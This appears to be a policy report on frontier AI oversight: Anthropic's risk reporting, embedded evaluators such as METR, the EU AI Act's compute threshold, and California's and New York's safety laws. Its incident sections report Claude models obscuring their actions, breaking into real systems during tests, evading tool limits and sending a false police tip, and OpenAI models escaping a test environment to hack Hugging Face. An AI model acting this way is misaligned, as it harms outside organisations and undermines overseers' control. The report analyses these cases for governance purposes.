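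The monitoring also has to work. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took unacceptable actions to get around obstacles in its tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

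Anthropic's policy now covers some internal models, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Within 30 days of deciding that the policy covers such a model, the company must publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. By then, the model may have been in use for a month or more.

### When the test itself goes wrong

Even the tests can harm people outside the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

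Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In the fourth, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into somebody's system. Anthropic did not learn of it until August, when staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had overlooked. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

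Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, was a broader disclosure. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

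Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have little to check its judgement against. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

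Most of these cases involved bad behaviour and poor containment more than any new skill, but they show that rules on testing have to cover how developers run the tests. However, testing a model without internet access may reveal less about what it could do with access, so developers will need realistic copies of the web if they want tests that are both safe and informative.

### Outsiders inside the company

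Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testers have been brought in too late. Until recently, they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Testers who can only query a finished model cannot learn, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

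Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. In October, Anthropic went further and began giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. They have company equipment and a place to work in its offices, and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

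Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that publishing some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can review that evidence on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. Anthropic likens them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) also stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

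In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this and to say which findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. The spring report required far less trust because, apart from exceptions that METR noted, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

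SE Gyges (2026) disputes that METR deserves that trust, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. METR also discloses that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

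In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. However, METR lacks the legal powers of a government bank examiner, and its access depends on Anthropic's permission. It can warn the public that something is wrong, which is valuable, but it can't make Anthropic stop. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has added that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

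OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations that study how models work and behave: the nonprofit Transluce and the company Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope may matter as much as the redactions, because evaluators can't report on what they weren't allowed to examine.

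Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, about a month before those agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

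These accounts do not settle who is right. A company can have good reason to punish a leak, even when the information goes to an evaluator it works with. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow have reason to say less. Agreements with evaluators should therefore state in writing what staff may share and with whom, and protect those who stay within the rules. Otherwise, even evaluators who work on site may hear mainly what management has approved.

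## The EU AI Act and its training-compute threshold

Evaluators working inside AI companies can examine only what the companies let them see, but under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority can demand information and access to a model, and can fine a developer that breaks the rules. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

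The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to highly capable models and have a large effect, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The word "foreseeable" fits awkwardly with skills that nobody forecast, so much depends on how the law selects models and what it requires developers to look for.

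### Which models the law covers

Under *Article 51* (European Commission text of July 2026), a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities". In practice, this means it is among the most advanced models of its time (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies.

Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), notes that companies allocate compute well before a large training run. The notice can therefore be due before the model exists.

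As the two articles are worded, a developer must also notify the Commission about a model below the compute threshold if tests show that it matches the most advanced models. This covers emergent capabilities in principle, including ones that nobody trained for or forecast, but only once the developer has found them.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). This is difficult because tests can rarely show that a model lacks a skill. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense, since the developer knows the model best and gains from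 releasing it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The first criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

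A model's reach can also count toward designation. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has proposed a way to measure reach, because a bias in a widely used model can do large-scale harm even if the model is far from the frontier. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Designation is the Act's remedy for a small model with a surprising capability, but it takes effect only after someone has noticed the capability and the Commission has acted. By then, people may have been using the model for months.

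### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and backpropagation takes about four more.

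A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the EU line but well below 10^26, the figure California uses. Some other hypothetical models show how size and data trade off:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
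| 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those models, N should include only the parameters used to process each token.

The hardware gives a second estimate of training compute. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, they carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with the data centre's records could compare this with the developer's figure.

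### What developers then have to do

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

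Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so none of these duties amounts to licensing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties but not from these.

The duties are broad, which suits a technology whose capabilities are hard to forecast. The Act requires developers to keep up with the state of the art in testing, rather than naming benchmarks that models soon saturate. But this requirement is vague, so a company could run a minimal set of tests and argue that they were the best available.

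### The Code of Practice and unforeseen skills

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that adds detail to the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter addresses unforeseen capabilities in several places.

Developers that sign it choose points during a model's development to run lighter tests, many of them automated. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools the model can use. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Testing during development is sensible, but strong models saturate light automated tests first. The full assessment may also come after the developer's own staff have used the model for weeks.

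The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This requirement addresses skills that nobody trained for more directly than anything else in the Code. Developers must also look for other systemic risks and examine four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic signed the Code, so it had committed to assessing hacking even though its own policy had no threshold for it when Mythos Preview arrived.

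Signatories to the Code sort risks into tiers based largely on a model's capabilities, and leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to elicit its best performance, and safeguards that users get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, which is probably wise given Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold buffer, but this will make it hard for outsiders to say when a margin is too small.

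The Code also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. These forecasts will often be wrong, as the forecasts of hacking skill were in 2026, but they leave a record. If a company's models keep reaching tiers earlier than it predicted, the AI Office has good reason to ask for wider margins.

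Assessment continues after release. A developer must update its report on a model if a change or event seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, new tools, more compute when the model runs, or a serious incident. It must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting when a model shows an unexpected capability. The Code requires developers to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for assigning these roles and notes that the people in them need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

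Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties, but must show by other means that they comply.

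Signing a code does not prove compliance either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments formally called *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

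The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the compute threshold and the four duties are unchanged. It postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a typical chatbot. For those systems, the office can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, though many of the relevant people and records are in the United States.

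### Is compute a good trigger?

The main argument for a compute threshold, made by Anderljung and colleagues, is that a developer can easily calculate training compute before training starts. Measuring loss, the alternative that OpenAI favours, requires a finished or partly trained model, as does testing capabilities.

A developer can easily calculate how much compute it used for training, but the Commission needs records from the data centre to catch a false report. In a November 2026 letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report about compute and test results. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

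The larger problem is that training compute is only loosely tied to capability. Under Recital 111 of the Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Compute is a fairly good predictor among models built at the same time with similar methods, but a poor one over several years. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, four times the EU threshold, could be matched three years later by one that takes 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

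As training compute grows, the threshold also covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Raising it would exclude those models, but it would also exclude more small, capable ones. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary. A change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

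Distillation weakens the link further. Training a 10-billion-parameter student model on 2 trillion tokens generated by a 400-billion-parameter teacher takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating those tokens takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about a sixth of the EU threshold, unless the teacher's own training also counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model remains in the general-purpose category. But a rival that distils someone else's model may not know how much compute went into the teacher.

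The Act counts cumulative compute, and Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. Reinforcement learning by the developer should therefore count too, which makes training after pre-training less of a loophole than critics sometimes suggest. However, a little well-chosen training can add a great deal of skill, so the same number of FLOP can improve a model more in one kind of training than in another. Training that customers add after release is harder to track because no single company sees the total.

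The EU AI Act does not count the compute used to run a model, so a model's total under the Act, like its loss, stays the same however long the model works on a problem.

Defenders of the threshold accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an "initial filter". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) grants that the criticisms are reasonable but argues that compute makes it easy to identify, "albeit imperfectly", the systems that deserve more attention from regulators. Closer study can then establish which of them are dangerous.

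This is a good reply if selection imposes little burden and something else catches the models the filter misses. An unnecessary evaluation does little harm, while a missed model that can attack a power grid could do a great deal. So a filter should have a low threshold and trigger only light duties. The EU's threshold instead triggers the full set of duties immediately, unless the developer successfully argues for an exception. Models below it can still be brought under those duties by designation, but this depends on the AI Office learning of a dangerous capability in time.

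*Training Compute Thresholds* discusses alternatives to raw compute, including risk estimates, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. A threshold based on effective compute would go out of date more slowly, but someone would have to measure how much each company's secret methods had improved. Because a count of operations can't show whether a model has learned biology or hacking, a regulator would do better to use raw compute only to trigger the first notice and to use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

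### Rules before development

Some critics think even a well-designed test before release comes too late. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that governments should define which systems are too dangerous to build and require safety guarantees before development starts.

Janků points out that some problems appear only in use. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its release, and people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day. Further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Janků also raises the familiar worries that a model might recognise a test or be stolen before release, and that competing companies have reason to rush their tests. If agents kept learning after release, their test results would go out of date.

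The risk of theft is the strongest argument for acting early, because it begins as soon as a dangerous model exists. The point about late surprises both supports and complicates the case for acting early. If testers cannot find every skill in a finished model, a developer can hardly guarantee before training that no dangerous skill will appear. A law that demanded such a guarantee would in effect ban large training runs, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

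More modest rules before training, such as the security checks and small-scale experiments that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, do not require anyone to know which skills will emerge. The EU's early notification is a small step toward such rules, and a compute threshold is most useful for this purpose.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office began enforcement with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The office can also evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission prefers to hold technical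 discussions first and use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal for internal deployment because outsiders can barely see it.

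By then the Commission had real incidents to ask about: Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, and a case OpenAI disclosed in July in which its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and raised the possibility of a recall, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

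In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk recounts that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

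Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

A case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development. Recital 97 also supports a broad reading, because it exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models but adds that models with systemic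 risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The Commission's case looks much stronger for a model that later went on sale in the EU than for a prototype the company never released, because selling the model obliged the developer to account fully for its risks, including any that arose in development. The people Bloomberg spoke to think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. If the legal experts are right, a European regulator could question a company about a dangerous skill in a model it sells, but might have no power over the same skill while the company was still testing the model.

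## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they look for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. SB 53 clearly covers models in internal use, while lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law applies to a model that a company is still testing. California's requirements are much lighter than the EU's, and no developer needs the state's permission to train, use or release a model.

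### Who has to comply, and for which dangers

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

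Smaller developers above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish a few basic facts with each release, such as the model's intended uses. They also must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. The law defines size by revenue, which is an odd measure of who can build a dangerous model, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would count as small.

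A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

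The word "foreseeable" causes the same problem here as in the EU's definition. The part about hacking describes a model that attacks by itself. It arguably doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model like Mythos Preview to break into a power grid and directs every step of the attack, even though this is one of the most likely ways for such a skill to do harm.

### What developers have to disclose

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and internal use. The law doesn't set thresholds or name tests. It requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company that honestly described a weak approach could comply.

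A company that breaks its published framework violates the law, so a voluntary policy becomes a legal commitment, at least until the company rewrites it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law does not forbid such a change.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish this on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to react beforehand. The developer defines in its own framework how much further training makes a model "substantially modified".

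The most unusual duty concerns internal use. A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. They could inform the state about risks during the period when a company's staff can use a model but the public can't. But a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing to summarise, and the law doesn't fix how often it must make one.

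### One model, from discovery to report

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model can shut down a water-treatment plant without human help. Nobody trained it to do this, and the developer did not test for it.

| Day | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff start using the model widely | The developer must follow its own framework. It need not tell the state that the model exists. |
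| 20 | An engineer discovers the skill in a simulation | No report. The developer must do whatever its framework prescribes for such a case, if anything. |
| 45 | During a test, the model breaks into another company's network and causes $2 million of damage, but hurts nobody | Usually no report |
| 90 | The quarterly summary falls due | A confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use |
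| 120 | The developer releases the model | A public report on its risk assessments, but no approval |
| 150 | The model escapes a customer's control and cuts off a hospital's water, and a patient dies | A report to the state within 15 days of discovery. If more people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. |

The state would first hear of the skill on day 90, which is 70 days after the engineer found it. If the developer never wrote an assessment of the skill, the state might not hear of it until after the death.

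The long silence comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, a death or injury after loss of control, or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A dangerous skill that nobody has used fits none of the four, and the break-in on day 45 would count only if it involved such deception.

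This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. A better rule would require developers to report confidentially within days of finding that a model has crossed one of their own capability thresholds or has a dangerous skill that their tests had missed. The state could enforce this rule without knowing the right tests in advance.

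SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says leaving out such a case was a mistake. He also wrote SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 before signing SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

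### Whistleblowers and fines

An engineer who discovers a new capability during training might want to warn the state if the company doesn't. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

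However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer who discovered a dangerous skill while building a product might not qualify. California's older labour law protects more employees, but mainly when they report a violation of the law, and having a dangerous model is not a violation. SB 53 also omits outside evaluators such as METR from the list of people an employee may tell, though contact with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

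The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, while the EU can fine a developer 3 percent of turnover or more. Such a fine will hardly deter a company competing closely with its rivals. Bad publicity from being caught in a false statement is probably a bigger risk to the company.

Violations of SB 53 are hard to catch. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a model or order a test.

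### The law after a year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Under it, companies design their own risk management, since they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies get the material to check what the companies claim. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned.

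The checking is the weaker half so far. Singer and colleagues want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list decisions officials still have to make, including how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. One contributor to their report has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the office that receives the companies' reports, so they know the subject well but are not outside observers.

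The public can see little of what companies have told the state. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised information about incidents until January 2027. Confidentiality is reasonable for a report that explains how a model could attack a water plant, but for now it prevents anyone outside the government from judging whether companies report too little.

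SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that a company can apply before training. Only the legislature can make the changes, and the review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the definitions that matter most for unforeseen capabilities.

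In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

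On 7 December lawmakers introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that the bill brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place" but still has technical faults to fix.

### New York's version

As passed in June 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The rewritten law, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and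 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rise to as much as $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that the New York law has no whistleblower provisions like California's.

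The more important difference may be that New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write rules under the RAISE Act as well as enforce it. If a model posed a kind of danger that the framework requirements did not cover, the department might be able to ask for more detail within months, while California's legislature would have to pass another bill. The department's experience with banks should help with audits and filings, though it will need to hire people who understand models.

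### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for disclosure is that nobody knows which tests to require. If lawmakers had written the best hacking benchmarks of 2025 into SB 53, Mythos Preview would have reached the top of some of them within months. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found no agreed way to evaluate even a model's skill at hacking or its help with biological weapons. *Regulating the Frontier*, by the American Enterprise Institute (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

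Disclosure also creates a record. If a company committed in its framework to a certain test, and a dangerous skill emerged that the test should have detected, investigators would know to examine that test.

But the same ignorance makes the disclosures hard to use. When each developer chooses its own tests, a reader can't easily compare two reports or tell whether a model did well because it is safe or because the test was easy. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague agreement, because the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do but not to prove that it works.

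This criticism is right about verification, which does not require the state to prescribe benchmarks. An independent tester with access to the model could look for skills the developer's tests missed and check whether the published results were accurate. Requiring disclosure was a sensible first law for 2025, but by late 2026, after models had broken into real systems, it was hard to defend letting companies both choose the tests and check the results.

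### The fight over state laws

Illinois has since passed a similar law, and companies object that they may soon face 50 different sets of rules. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

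The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every such move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported its view that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though federal agencies can challenge one in court. Congress has a much stronger power to override state laws, and SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

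In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and block state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

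A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would require transparency reports and audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It also includes an emergency power and would override state law for only three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Great American AI Act was still a draft in December (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January.

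The complaint that state AI laws conflict is weak for now, because New York copied most of California's law and CSIS finds the same few measures recurring in state and foreign rules. It will become stronger if California starts requiring particular tests or limiting AI research and other states adopt different rules. There is also a good case for national rules on AI's biological and nuclear weapons risks, since federal agencies hold classified knowledge that no state has.

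The timing of a federal override matters, however, because the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would leave a federal body to develop the missing evaluation methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. If Congress blocked state laws on the day it passed such a framework, developers could spend much of a three-year override with no state duty to report and no working federal one. Congress could avoid this gap by starting the override only once the federal system was running.

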